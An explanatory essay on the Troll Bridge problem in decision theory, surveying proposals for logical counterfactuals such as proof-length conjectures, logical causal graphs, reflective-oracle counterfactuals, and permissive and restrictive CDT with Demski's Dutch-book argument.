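The commenter's reply to these objections is better than the speech about the ball. The agent's beliefs are theorems, and one of them is about what kind of agent it is. We can see from outside that if an agent with this code crosses, PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about itself. The poor result doesn't show that it reasoned badly. An agent built to act only once it was certain that its logic was consistent would never act, because that certainty doesn't exist, but it wouldn't be making a mistake.

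On this reply, whether the agent's beliefs are correct is a separate question from whether anyone should build such an agent. A designer could get 10 by having the agent check the option of staying before the option of crossing, at least with the original troll. But an agent already at the bridge can't change its code and has to work out what follows from the code it has.

When Eisenstat first described his counterexample in 2015, he considered a similar defence, that a counterfactual may be correct only relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so we say that the agent would have got 10. An agent that reasons in PA doesn't know this, so it can think of itself as controlling whether PA is consistent. Someone in the same discussion raised the idea that the agent could consistently believe that its own free choice makes PA inconsistent, but mostly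 didn't accept it.

Eisenstat wasn't convinced either. If the agent merely knew less than we do, one would expect it to have no view about what crossing leads to, but it has a definite view that is wrong. Someone who accepts the inferential theory can answer that the agent has a view because it knows from the code that it crosses only if PA is inconsistent, whatever else it doesn't know.

States of knowledge also raise a problem for people who say that the agent would have got 10. Anyone who knows the code and is certain that PA is consistent can deduce that the agent stays, so they give crossing probability 0 and can't condition on it. Their judgement that the bridge would have held must therefore rest on a counterfactual that keeps PA consistent and changes only the action, rather than on adding "the agent crosses" to everything they know. A defender of the inferential theory can ask them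 to explain what kind of counterfactual this is.

### An argument about chess

Demski's own case against the agent began with an example from chess. He argued that when you consider a move, you have to work out its consequences without assuming that you must have gone mad to make it. Otherwise you might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because you avoid it.

In his example, you can force checkmate in four moves by putting your queen in danger. You reason that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would fail to carry out a checkmate in four. You conclude that if you make the move, you will probably fail to complete the checkmate, so you don't make the move.

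Gurkenglas saw nothing wrong with this reasoning. He argued that a weak player with only some evidence that giving up a queen will work should remember that it usually fails, and that a player who can prove the move fails should believe the proof. Gurkenglas asked for a game like chess in which an agent that requires proof would reason this way and score worse than some other agent. Demski suggested a game in which the opponent plays the troll and defeats a certain strategy only if the player chose it for a dumb reason. But this is Troll Bridge in the form of a chess-like game, and Demski guessed that it wasn't what Gurkenglas wanted.

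Gurkenglas then argued that predicting your own mistakes can be sensible. If your skill varies from day to day and your last few moves were bad, you shouldn't rely on your skill today. You can work this out in advance, and be careful about moves that look especially good to bad players and turn out especially badly for them.

He gave a more elaborate example in which three parts of a chess player's mind vote on each move, and nobody knows how much each vote counts. Johnny likes good chess, Timmy likes moving big pieces, and Spike wants to win given what the other two are like. Moves A and B both start a plan that wins 80% of the time if Johnny carries it out alone, but Timmy would ruin it. Move C wins 75% of the time if Johnny is in control. Timmy gives no support to A, a little to B and full support to C. Spike wants the plan to go ahead only if he and Johnny can outvote Timmy, so he votes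 for A and against B. If the player chooses B anyway, Timmy's vote probably counts for a lot, and the plan will probably fail. Spike therefore has to treat the player's choice of move as evidence about how well the player will play afterwards.

Demski conceded that it makes perfect sense to expect bad moves after a move that looks bad, and that if the agent at the bridge is reasoning like this, its reasoning makes sense too. But he still held that the expectation makes no sense if the only reason the first move looks bad is that you expect bad moves after it. He admitted that he had no natural example of anyone reasoning in this circular way, but thought this unsurprising, since it would be a crazy way to reason.

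The original queen example isn't a case of it, because the player starts with an independent reason to think such moves are foolish, namely that poor players make them. Does the agent at the bridge have an independent reason to think crossing is foolish?

### Why the defence works better for the agent that needs proof

Demski could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent does have one. The agent can't know that crossing is safe, and it is built never to take a risk without proof, so it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The plain argument at the start of this section supports this view, because it relies on the agent's demand for proof, the troll's rule and Gödel's second theorem, and not on any earlier verdict that crossing is bad. The agent can therefore satisfy even the narrower principle that Demski kept.

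He thought the agent that weighs probabilities was "completely wrong". This agent may cross as a calculated risk, so it has no prior reason to think crossing is foolish. Even if it thought crossing was probably foolish, it shouldn't be certain of it.

The plain argument fails for this agent. If the agent crosses, then either P(cross) = 0 or it expected more from crossing than from staying. In the second case, it hasn't proved its own consistency or done anything else foolish, so the bridge holds. The proof can rule out this case only by assuming that PA has already proved that crossing yields −10. So the agent counts crossing as foolish because it has judged crossing to be bad, which is the pattern Demski objected to in chess.

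An outside observer who knows that the agent has accepted the proof, and then sees it cross, should still expect an explosion. The observer can treat the agent's low opinion of crossing as a fact about the agent, like any other line of its code, whereas the agent is still forming that opinion and can't start from it. This difference matters less for the proof-based agent, because the observer needs to know only that the agent demands proof, and the agent knows that about itself before it reaches any conclusion about the bridge.

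A defender can still say that the theorem is true of both agents, and that an agent that respects logic can't ignore it. But for the agent that weighs probabilities, the opposite expectation would also have come true. If it expected 10 from crossing, it would cross for that reason, the troll would leave the bridge alone, and it would get 10.

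## The view that logic has a correct order of dependence

People who say that the bridge would have held need a counterfactual in which the agent crosses and PA stays consistent. But the agent's program returns "stay", and what a program returns is a fact of arithmetic, so they are supposing something mathematically impossible. They need a rule for which other mathematical facts to keep when they suppose this. Some have hoped for an objective rule, based on a fixed order in which mathematical facts depend on one another, as effects depend on causes. If PA's consistency came before the agent's action in this order, the agent could suppose that it crossed without supposing that PA was inconsistent.

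### Impossible suppositions in philosophy

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, every counterpossible is true. "If A were true, B would be true" means that B is true in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make the counterfactual false. If the program cannot return "cross", then it is true both that the bridge would hold if it did and that the bridge would blow up if it did, so an agent cannot use these counterfactuals to choose.

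The agent could ask what would happen if its body crossed, instead of what would happen if its program returned "cross". A robot whose program returns "stay" could still walk onto the bridge if a circuit misfired. Lewis thought the closest world in which someone acts differently is usually one where a small miracle happens just before the act. In such a world the program still returns "stay", PA is consistent and the bridge holds, so the agent expects 10 and crosses.

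This reading leads to worse results when other programs resemble the agent's. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes two copies of one deterministic program that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A misfire in one copy doesn't affect the other, so each treats the probability p that the other cooperates as fixed. It expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. Both copies therefore defect and get 1, although they were bound to do the same thing and could have had 2. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should consider a change in what its program returns, since both copies share the program, but this brings back counterpossibles.

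Many philosophers deny that all counterpossibles, conditionals with impossible antecedents, are true. For example, no program can decide which sentences of first-order logic are valid. It seems true, and for a good reason, that if a program could do this, another could decide which programs halt, but it seems false that a program could then also decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. Computability theorists have an exact rule for such cases. They give a machine an oracle for the impossible task, leave its other powers unchanged, and work out what it can then compute. An agent at the bridge needs a similar rule that covers its own output.

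Daniel Nolan and later writers add impossible worlds to the possible ones. On their account, a counterpossible is true if its "then" part holds in the most similar worlds where its "if" part holds, all of which are impossible. Applying this to Troll Bridge requires deciding which of two impossible worlds is more similar to the actual one. In one, the program returns "cross" contrary to its code, while PA is consistent and the bridge holds. In the other, the program runs exactly as written, but something counts as a proof of 0 = 1, so the program returns "cross" and the bridge blows up. Most people would probably say that breaking one step of a computation is a smaller change than adding a proof that doesn't exist, but the agent needs a general measure of similarity before it can use the account.

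Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak interpret counterlogicals, which suppose that a law of logic fails, as shifts of convention. On their view, someone who supposes that the law of excluded middle fails is temporarily speaking as if different rules governed "not" and "or". An agent could adopt a convention under which its program counts as returning "cross". Whether PA still counts as consistent depends on what else the convention reinterprets. Their account seems more useful for explaining how people can talk sensibly about logical laws failing than for choosing an action, because the payoff doesn't depend on how anyone uses words.

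More recent work tries to do without worlds. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) starts from the practice of inference. It gives formal rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions and distinguishes different ways of making an assumption. For Troll Bridge, such rules would have to settle whether someone who assumes that the agent crosses may use the agent's code to infer why it crossed.

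### Short proofs as a guide

At a workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a rule that needs no measure of similarity between worlds. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ → ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ → not ψ", then ψ would follow if φ were true.

One of his examples concerned P and NP. "P = NP" is the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A quick method for 3SAT, a problem about logical formulas, would make all such problems quick to solve, so it would imply P = NP. The proof of this is short and well known. If P ≠ NP, one might also prove that a quick method for 3SAT implies P ≠ NP, by proving that no quick method exists, but that would require solving one of the hardest open problems in mathematics.

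Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He had no definition of what would really follow from φ, only examples that people agree on. "Much shorter" could mean half as long until somebody found a counterexample. He didn't choose a formal system, because he didn't want a refutation to rest on a sentence that PA can't prove but a stronger theory can prove quickly. The conjecture gives no answer when the two proofs have similar lengths.

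Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong, but their first attempts to refute it failed. Eisenstat then found the example that became Troll Bridge. Let φ be A = 1 and let ψ be U = 0. PA proves φ → ψ and has no proof of φ → not ψ. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have got 0 if it had taken action 1. The same comparison with □⊥ in place of ψ implies that PA would have been inconsistent.

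*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers the possible objection that a nonexistent proof has no length to compare. It uses an agent whose search stops at proofs of length n. PA then proves both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10, but its proof of the first has a length of order log n, while any proof of the second is longer than n. The conjecture therefore fails under any reasonable meaning of "much shorter".

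### The repaired conjecture

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* describes a repair that came out of a later workshop. Before comparing proofs, one adds the axioms one wants to hold fixed, even if they contradict φ. Let d(ψ) be the length of the shortest proof of ψ from φ and all these axioms. The value of ψ, which works somewhat like a probability, is

v(ψ) = d(¬ψ) / (d(ψ) + d(¬ψ))

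If the shortest proof of ψ has 100 symbols and the shortest proof of ¬ψ has 900, the value of ψ is 0.9. The value is still informative when the axioms are inconsistent, as long as every proof of a contradiction is long.

In Eisenstat's example, one holds fixed that PA is consistent and adds A = 1. These assumptions contradict each other, because PA proves A = 1 → □⊥. But one can prove U = 10 in a few steps from the code of U. Proving U = 0 takes much longer, because one has to go through Gödel's second theorem, find the contradiction and derive U = 0 from it. The repaired rule therefore gives "U = 10" a value close to 1, which is the answer most people want.

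The proposal gives this answer because somebody decided to hold the consistency of PA fixed. It also covers only an outsider's judgement about what would have happened to the agent, not what an agent would do if it used these values to choose.

The values work best when φ is hard to refute. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since its proof is very long. A false equation such as 52 × 63 = 3126 (the correct product is 3276) quickly leads to a contradiction. One reader thought that this equation would imply 51 × 63 = 3063, which is 63 less, but surely not that some map needs five colours. Comparing proof lengths does little to separate these two claims, because a short contradiction gives short proofs of both and of their negations. The values also don't account for a historical case in the post. Before Russell found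 his paradox, mathematicians reasoned mostly coherently from naive set theory, although its axioms quickly lead to a contradiction.

Eisenstat refuted the repaired conjecture as well. He later said his counterexample was not deep, since it is easy to find statements that are hard to evaluate. An example of the same general kind shows how this causes trouble. Let X be a false claim about the result of a very long calculation. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves X, and otherwise takes action 2. The payoff of action 1 is 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false. Hold fixed that PA is sound, and suppose that the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves X, so X is true, and the payoff is 10. This proof is short, while a proof that the payoff is 0 has to include the long calculation. So the value of "U = 10" is close to 1. But X is false whatever the agent does, and an agent that took action 1 would presumably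 get 0.

A reader who discussed the counterexample at first thought that 10 was an acceptable answer, and that the argument merely reasoned backwards from the action to the mathematical fact that must have produced it. The reader then noticed that the original conjecture had failed because of the same kind of backward step. Replacing every copy of the agent's program with a constant avoids this step, but it misses programs with different code that check the same mathematical facts. The reader concluded that a theory needs some backward inference to handle such programs, and kept the conjecture as the best candidate for an objective rule.

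Anyone who wants to forbid backward inference altogether faces a difficulty. Suppose my program cooperates if it finds a certain proof, and yours, which somebody else wrote, cooperates if it finds the same proof. To see that you will do what I do, I have to infer from my own cooperation that the proof exists. The agent at the bridge reasons backward in the same way when it infers an inconsistency from its crossing.

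Other proposals build proof length into probabilities. *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior* builds an impossible world from sentences drawn at random. If φ → ψ has a simple proof, the world will probably include the simple axioms that proof needs before ψ comes up, and ψ then follows. This works in only one direction, since a simple proof of φ → ψ doesn't make φ likely given ψ. *Counterfactual Induction* modifies logical induction so that questions about impossible worlds have well-defined answers based on proof length. Unless something keeps PA's consistency fixed, both seem to face the same problem at the bridge, where the short proof is the one that ends in an explosion.

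### Cutting links in a logical graph

Eisenstat's diagnosis is that the proof goes "causally backwards". One possible remedy is to draw a graph of logical facts and cut the arrows pointing into the action, as CDT does with a causal graph.

In a graph of this view, arrows run from "PA is consistent" to "what the proof search finds", from there to the action, and from the action to the payoff. Another arrow runs directly from PA's consistency to the payoff, because of the troll. To evaluate crossing, the agent cuts the arrow from the proof search to the action and sets the action to "cross". This affects only the payoff, so the agent keeps whatever probability it had that PA is inconsistent. If that probability is one in a thousand, the agent expects 10 − 20 × 0.001, or 9.98, from crossing, so it crosses. This simple calculation failed for the agent that conditioned on its own action.

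So this remedy works if someone supplies the graph. Soares and Fallenstein try to use such graphs for agents in general. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies, they add a node for the output of the shared program, with arrows to both copies' actions. The agent considers setting this node to each of "cooperate" and "defect" and follows the arrows. It cooperates because both actions change together.

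They find two things undefined. One is how to get the graph from a description of the world. The agent would have to recognise its own program inside other machines, perhaps in a different programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Exact copies are the easiest case, but an opponent might instead do the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and the graph would then need a separate node for the random element.

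Soares and Fallenstein also have no rule for how a change spreads from one logical fact to another. If a program explicitly copies the agent's output, its own output should clearly change when the agent's does. The answer is less clear for a program that never refers to the agent and whose output is merely correlated with the agent's, or for another agent that acts on an imperfect model of this one. An arrow in an ordinary causal graph represents something that can be tested by experiment, but nobody can intervene on a fact of arithmetic to see which other facts change.

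Eisenstat himself became pessimistic about the graph. He thought it absurd that 417 × 596 = 248532 should objectively come before or after 251 × 622 = 156122, though he saw the appeal of placing easy facts before difficult ones, especially when many other facts depend on the easy ones. The tools we have don't seem to be the right kind for finding such an order.

One suggestion was to use proof length as a clock, so that a fact with a proof of length k appears at time k and influences only later facts. In the same discussion, Daniel Satanove pointed out that the clock would probably work just as well if one delayed every proof of a sentence of the form a + b = c by one step. If so, the order reflects how some agent learns theorems rather than a property of mathematics itself.

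Eisenstat also saw problems with an order that depends on what an agent knows. In a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the money before it chooses, yet may still have to consider what would be in the box if it chose differently. It has to reason counterfactually about something it already knows, so an order based only on its uncertainty can't be right.

One order that is easy to write down puts the agent's decision first and makes everything else depend on it. Eisenstat noted that this works wherever the proof-based agent works. But at the bridge it makes PA's consistency depend on whether the agent crosses, which is the mistake the graph was supposed to correct.

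### Proof search in place of a graph

The other formalisation in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* is the proof-based agent again, which needs no graph. It searches the outcomes from best to worst, as Fallenstein's agent did. It doesn't have to locate itself in the world, because a proof about the world program will cover every place where the agent's output matters, however obscure the code.

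Soares and Fallenstein accept that this agent needs a halting oracle, since they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program. They worry more about cases with no useful proofs, which can arise because the world is random or because PA is too weak. To handle a random world, the agent would need to calculate expected utility given that its program returned something it doesn't return, which has probability 0. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic would then fail, or how this would affect other programs. They also aren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

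They also show that the method can't reliably judge other agents. Suppose a program always takes the action Low, which yields 1, when Med would have yielded 2 and High 3. Someone uses proof search to find which action would have been best, and checks Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't take Med, so it also proves that if the program takes Med, it gets 3, and the search wrongly picks Med.

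*Third-person counterfactuals* fixes this by adding a condition. An action leads to an outcome if PA proves that the action implies the outcome and PA doesn't prove that the agent doesn't take the action. The models of PA serve as impossible worlds. For the program that always takes Low, there is no model in which it takes Med, so the definition gives no answer instead of a wrong one. It also gives no answer if the action has different outcomes in different models.

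In Troll Bridge, this definition implies that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. There are models of PA in which the agent crosses, and the bridge blows up in all of them. The definition excludes the impossible world in which the program disobeys its code and PA stays consistent, because that world isn't a model of PA.

A commenter on that post suggested allowing any true extra axiom, as long as it doesn't rule out the action. This would help in problems where PA is merely too weak, but it doesn't help the agent at the bridge. PA proves that if the agent crosses, then □⊥, so the axiom ¬□⊥ rules out crossing and fails the condition. Axioms further up the ladder imply ¬□⊥ and fail for the same reason.

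Another participant in the 2015 workshop compared provability with causal graphs more directly. David Galles and Judea Pearl had given three axioms for causal counterfactuals:

- If you set x, then x is true.
- If setting x already makes w true, then setting w as well changes nothing.
- Suppose you have set x. If also setting w would make y true, and also setting y would make w true, then y is true without any further setting.

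We can translate "setting x makes y true" as □(x → y). The first two axioms then always hold. The last one, which Galles and Pearl call reversibility, can fail if x is consistent with y and w both being false.

Troll Bridge shows this failure. Let x be trivially true, let y be "the agent crosses", and let w be □⊥. PA proves that y and w are equivalent. By reversibility, the agent would have to cross without anyone setting anything, but PA doesn't prove that it crosses. Under this translation, the crossing and the inconsistency form a loop, whereas Eisenstat's graph has arrows in only one direction. A reader of the comparison defended the loop because a real causal loop might also have two stable states, with both facts true or both false. That may be so, but one can't cut the arrow into the action and leave PA's consistency unchanged if another arrow runs from the action to the inconsistency.

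### Demski's law of logical causality

Demski once proposed a "law of logical causality" for deciding the direction of dependence. Under this rule, if learning that an event happened would change the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of that action.

The idea comes from ratifiability, a condition the philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent knows it has made it. An agent that already knows its choice learns nothing more about it from earlier causes, such as a taste for smoking. If an event still gives the agent evidence about the action, the event must depend on something the agent doesn't know about itself. A perfect predictor's prediction is the main example.

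Newcomb's problem shows how this works for an agent that uses a logical inductor. Suppose the predictor knows only as much as the agent does, so that the closed box is worth 10q, where q is the agent's own probability that it will take one box. If the agent takes only that box, it loses 1, the value of the other box. It expects 10q − 1 from one box and 10q from both, so it takes both. If the predictor knows the action exactly, taking one box yields 9 and taking both yields 0, so the agent takes one. It must then treat the prediction as an effect of its choice, even though the prediction was made earlier.

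The law gives the wrong result at the bridge. Learning whether PA is consistent would change the probability the agent assigns to crossing, so under the law the agent must treat PA's consistency as an effect of crossing. A reader raised this about the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge. Demski agreed and said the agent seems to get into trouble because it treats PA's consistency this way.

The law therefore reverses the direction of dependence that Eisenstat's diagnosis requires. One could keep the law and make an exception for PA's consistency, but that would require a reason why a prediction can depend on the agent's choice and PA's consistency can't. The law doesn't provide one, because it is stated only in terms of probabilities. Demski suspected that the law can't be justified for Troll Bridge. He later required that the world respond the same way to exploratory and deliberate actions,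 and called this a sort of "no Troll Bridge" condition. He also thought the whole proposal badly needed a formal statement.

### Counterfactuals from reflective oracles

Nisan, another contributor to the same forums, tried to define good counterfactuals without using proofs in PA. The proposal uses a reflective oracle, which *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offered as a foundation for game theory. A program can ask the oracle whether another program, which may also consult the oracle, returns 1 with a probability above some threshold. The oracle avoids paradoxes because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. An agent can use it to reason about a world that contains the agent.

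In Nisan's framework, the payoff depends on the action and on a hidden state of the world. The agent occasionally explores. It sees an observation that encodes both the hidden state and whether it is exploring, but it doesn't know the code. To evaluate an action, it goes through these steps:

1. It uses a guess about the code to infer the hidden state from the observation.
2. It forgets the observation but keeps its belief about the hidden state.
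3. It conditions on the action.

Forgetting the observation lets the agent condition on an action it isn't going to take, because every action has some probability once the agent no longer knows whether it is exploring. The agent chooses the guess that gives the highest expected utility in advance. Nisan proved that this agent gets as much utility as possible in the framework, given the required exploration.

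The framework can't represent Troll Bridge because its payoffs can't depend on whether the agent was exploring. Nisan thought that if someone extended the framework to allow this, the agent wouldn't cross.

The reason seems to be the same one that can stop a simple reinforcement learner from crossing. An agent that crosses only when it explores expects an explosion and otherwise stays, while an agent that usually crosses expects a good payoff and keeps crossing. Both patterns appear to fit Nisan's definitions, so the agent may refuse to cross, but Nisan didn't give the further argument needed to show that it must.

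Nisan suspected that the solution was to explore at every step of a logical inductor's reasoning. If the troll punishes exploration on day n, the agent could still learn from exploring on day n − 1. Nisan hadn't worked out the idea, and it isn't clear how it would help against a troll that punishes exploration every day.

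## The view that counterfactuals are learned, not deduced

Even if mathematics contains no objective order of dependence, agents may not need one to reason about counterfactuals. The rules of probability require only that a person's probabilities fit together, so that the probabilities of rain and of no rain tomorrow add up to 1. They don't determine how likely rain is. Eisenstat came to think of counterfactuals in the same way, as Demski explains in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. On this subjective theory, an agent may start with almost any beliefs about what its actions would lead to, provided they obey a few rules of coherence, and then correct them through experience.

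Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for CDT in the broad sense, which isn't tied to physical causation. Demski resisted the argument for a long time because he doubted anyone could say what the correct logical counterfactuals were. He gradually realised that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to specify them.

### Permissive CDT

Demski calls the minimal version of the theory permissive CDT. It adds a conditional, C(A|B), to the agent's language, which means "if B were the case, A would be the case". The conditional is basic, so nothing defines it in terms of proofs, probabilities or graphs. It has one axiom:

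C(A|B) and B together imply A

An agent that believes crossing would yield 10 can therefore test the belief by crossing. If it gets −10, the belief was false. The axiom doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take.

One can add more axioms, as long as they still allow a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. For example, a natural axiom would require exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) to be true. But Demski warns that borrowing too many rules from ordinary logic could make it impossible to suppose anything contradictory, in which case an agent that knew its own action would again have no counterfactuals about its other options.

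The agent takes whichever action has the highest counterfactual expected utility. It has no chicken rule and doesn't explore at random. Demski left out forced exploration because an agent forced to try everything would eventually press a button that destroyed the world. The agent can still experiment when it thinks that what it would learn justifies the expected loss.

This blocks the step of the Troll Bridge proof that infers, from a proof of cross → U = −10, that the agent can't have crossed for the payoff. The inference is valid for an agent that conditions on its action. For an agent that uses C, such a proof fixes the conditional expectation at −10, but the counterfactual expectation may still be 10. The agent may then have crossed because crossing looked better, in which case the troll doesn't blow up the bridge. PA can no longer derive cross → U = −10 from the assumption that it is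 provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The axiom can still make the agent's beliefs conflict with its actions. If PA had proved cross → U = −10, then "crossing would yield 10" and "the agent crosses" could not both be true, so an agent that respects logic could not give them probabilities that add up to more than 1. If it were confident that crossing would yield 10, it would have to think it unlikely that it would cross, even though its own rule made it cross. Demski's list of open problems includes which axioms allow an agent to pass Troll Bridge.

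### A bet against the theory

Demski rejects permissive CDT because of a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent accepts individually but that together are sure to lose it money. Philosophers use Dutch books to defend the rules of probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives a logical truth a probability below 1, say 0.9, and so accepts 0.90 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it is true. If they sell the ticket to a bookie at that price, they are certain to lose 0.10.

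Demski proposed a similar argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and published a more rigorous version in 2020. The argument applies to any agent whose counterfactual expectation for some action differs from its conditional expectation. The agent uses conditional expectations when it bets beforehand and counterfactual ones when it acts, and a bookie can make money from the difference.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the open box holds 1, and the closed box holds 10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. The agent gives each choice a probability of one half. Its conditional expectations are 10 for taking one box and 1 for taking both. But it believes that its choice can't change what is in the closed box, so its counterfactual expectations are 5 for one box and 6 for both. Let U be the payoff from the boxes alone.

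1. Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a ticket for 2. The ticket pays U − 5 if the agent takes one box and nothing if it takes both.
2. The agent expects U to be 10 if it takes one box, so the ticket has an even chance of paying 5. That makes it worth 2.5, and the agent buys it.
3. As the agent chooses between the boxes, the bookie offers to buy the ticket back for 1.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took one box, it would expect U to be 5, so the ticket would be worth nothing. If it took both, the ticket would pay nothing. In either case, it does better to sell.
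5. The agent has paid 2 and got back 1, so it has lost 1 whichever boxes it takes.

If the counterfactual expectation is higher than the conditional one, the bookie uses a ticket that pays the opposite amount. The bookie can set the prices using only the agent's own expectations and probabilities, without inside information.

A defender might say that by the time the agent sells, it has learned which action it is considering. Demski replies that it has made no new observation, and that considering an action is different from knowing one will take it. Besides, the agent sells no matter which action it considers. If it could foresee that, it shouldn't have bought the ticket.

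The argument assumes that the bets don't affect anything else, so buying the ticket must not change how likely the agent is to take one box, and the agent must not believe that it does. One reader objected that a bet on your own action can change what you do. Demski answered that the bookie can multiply all the amounts by 0.001, which makes the bets too small to matter unless the agent is almost indifferent. He admitted that this wasn't fully convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to things we control, although he didn't know what those laws would be.

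He also used a thought experiment about an imp that sits on your shoulder and predicts your actions without influencing them. He asked why the usual Dutch books, which apply to the imp, should not also apply to you. The reader pointed out that the imp never has to act, so it never gets to the point of selling the ticket back.

### Agents that know what they will do

The most serious objection is that the agent may already know what it will do. In the example, it expects to get 1 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, whatever the predictor did. If it knows that it always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, it can work out that it will take both. It then gives one-boxing a probability of 0, so the ticket is worth nothing to it from the start.

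Demski accepts this. His argument applies only to actions with a positive probability, and an agent that is certain of its choice only needs matching expectations for that action. But he thinks real agents are rarely certain. He also points out that a decision theory should give good advice to people who don't already follow it. Defenders of CDT rely on this when they use the Smoking Lesion, since it is hard to see how someone who strictly followed CDT or EDT could be in that situation.

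In a comment on the argument, Alex Mennen asked where the positive probabilities come from. Suppose they come from exploration, so that the agent deliberately takes both boxes but occasionally takes one at random. It buys the ticket because it might take one box at random. When it deliberately chooses both boxes and sells the ticket, it gives up nothing, because the ticket pays only if it takes one box. If exploration makes it take one box and keep the ticket, it collects, so it isn't certain to lose money.

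Demski replied that this agent escapes only because it doesn't always do what CDT recommends, and that CDT still recommends the losing trades. This objection is stronger against CDT as a theory of good advice than against a program that knows its own code, like the agent in Troll Bridge.

Others have made related arguments. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extend it to a Dutch book over time. The philosopher Arif Ahmed starts from the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know some identifiable alternative would leave you better off, which supports taking both boxes. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that the reasons for this principle equally support one about sequences of choices, and CDT appears to violate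 principles of this kind.

When Demski wrote *Dutch-Booking CDT*, he wasn't sure how much a Dutch book should count for. He noted that both CDT and EDT can lead an agent to make plans it later wants to abandon, though only CDT can be exploited in this way. Eisenstat had favoured something like permissive CDT for some time, but Demski reports that the argument eventually persuaded him.

### What repeated play can't teach

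An agent that began with bad counterfactuals might be expected to lose them through experience. Demski tests this by having a permissive CDT agent play the same Newcomb problem many times. The agent is a logical inductor, so its beliefs are prices set by competing traders. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Some traders accept a physical hypothesis, on which the choice doesn't affect the box, and others accept a logical hypothesis, on which the prediction varies with the choice:

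| | Physical hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the agent took one box | 10p | 10 |
| Payoff if the agent took both boxes | 1 + 10p | 1 |

Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates the market at first. In most rounds, the agent can predict that it will take both boxes, so p is close to 0. Both hypotheses then predict a payoff of about 1 for taking both boxes, so the result can't favour either.

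In some rounds, the agent may think the information from taking one box is worth almost exactly the payoff it would lose by doing so. The traders then can't predict the choice, and p is about one half. The physical hypothesis predicts 5 for one box and 6 for both, while the logical hypothesis still predicts 10 and 1. The logical hypothesis is right about the payoff whatever the agent does, so one would expect its supporters to make money.

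But under permissive CDT, claims about the action the agent didn't take remain on the market. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets 10. The axiom forces the price of the one-box payoff up to 10. The agent also learns that it took one box, so p is now 1, and the physical hypothesis puts the payoff from both boxes at 1 + 10, or 11. Under that hypothesis, the closed box was full and the agent would have gained 1 more by taking both. Nobody will ever observe what taking both boxes would have paid in that round, so the price can stay at 11 forever.

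The prices when p starts at one half are:

| Claim | Before the choice | After taking one box | After taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of one box | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Payoff of both boxes | 6 | 11 | 1 |

A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys the one-box claim at 5 and sells the two-box claim at 6. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains 5 on the first claim and loses 5 on the second. If the agent takes both, the trader loses 5 on the first and gains 5 on the second. So this trader breaks even at best, despite correctly predicting every payoff the agent receives.

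Demski tried and failed to show that the physical hypothesis would lose, but he hasn't proved that it survives. A reader doubted that traders who believe it could keep their money, because a claim about an untaken action is worth only what someone else will pay for it, and the other side won't pay 11. Demski replied that the logical traders seem to have to trade at prices the physical traders set, but said he would be pleased to be wrong.

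Eisenstat once defended the agent's belief as reasonable. The agent takes one box only as an experiment, so it may think that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty if the agent took one box for the money, and no experiment could refute this. Demski accepts that learning is impossible if the predictor behaves that way, but he doesn't think this possibility justifies a method of learning that always lets the physical hypothesis win. Such a method could also stop an agent from solving the five-and-ten problem by trying both bills.

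### Matching expectations without a rule that forces them to match

The Dutch book requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree, while Troll Bridge shows that an agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactuals by conditioning. Demski proposes, as a compromise, that the two expectations should agree in situations that actually arise but may differ inside a hypothetical. He calls a theory with this property restrictive CDT.

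His simplest example is an agent whose counterfactual expectations happen to be 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, whatever PA proves. The troll in this example blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses without expecting more from crossing than from staying. The Löbian proof again starts by supposing that PA proves cross → U = −10. Under this supposition, the conditional expectation of crossing is −10, but the counterfactual expectation is still 10. The agent therefore crosses, the troll does nothing, and U = 10. The proof fails because the supposition doesn't lead to an explosion.

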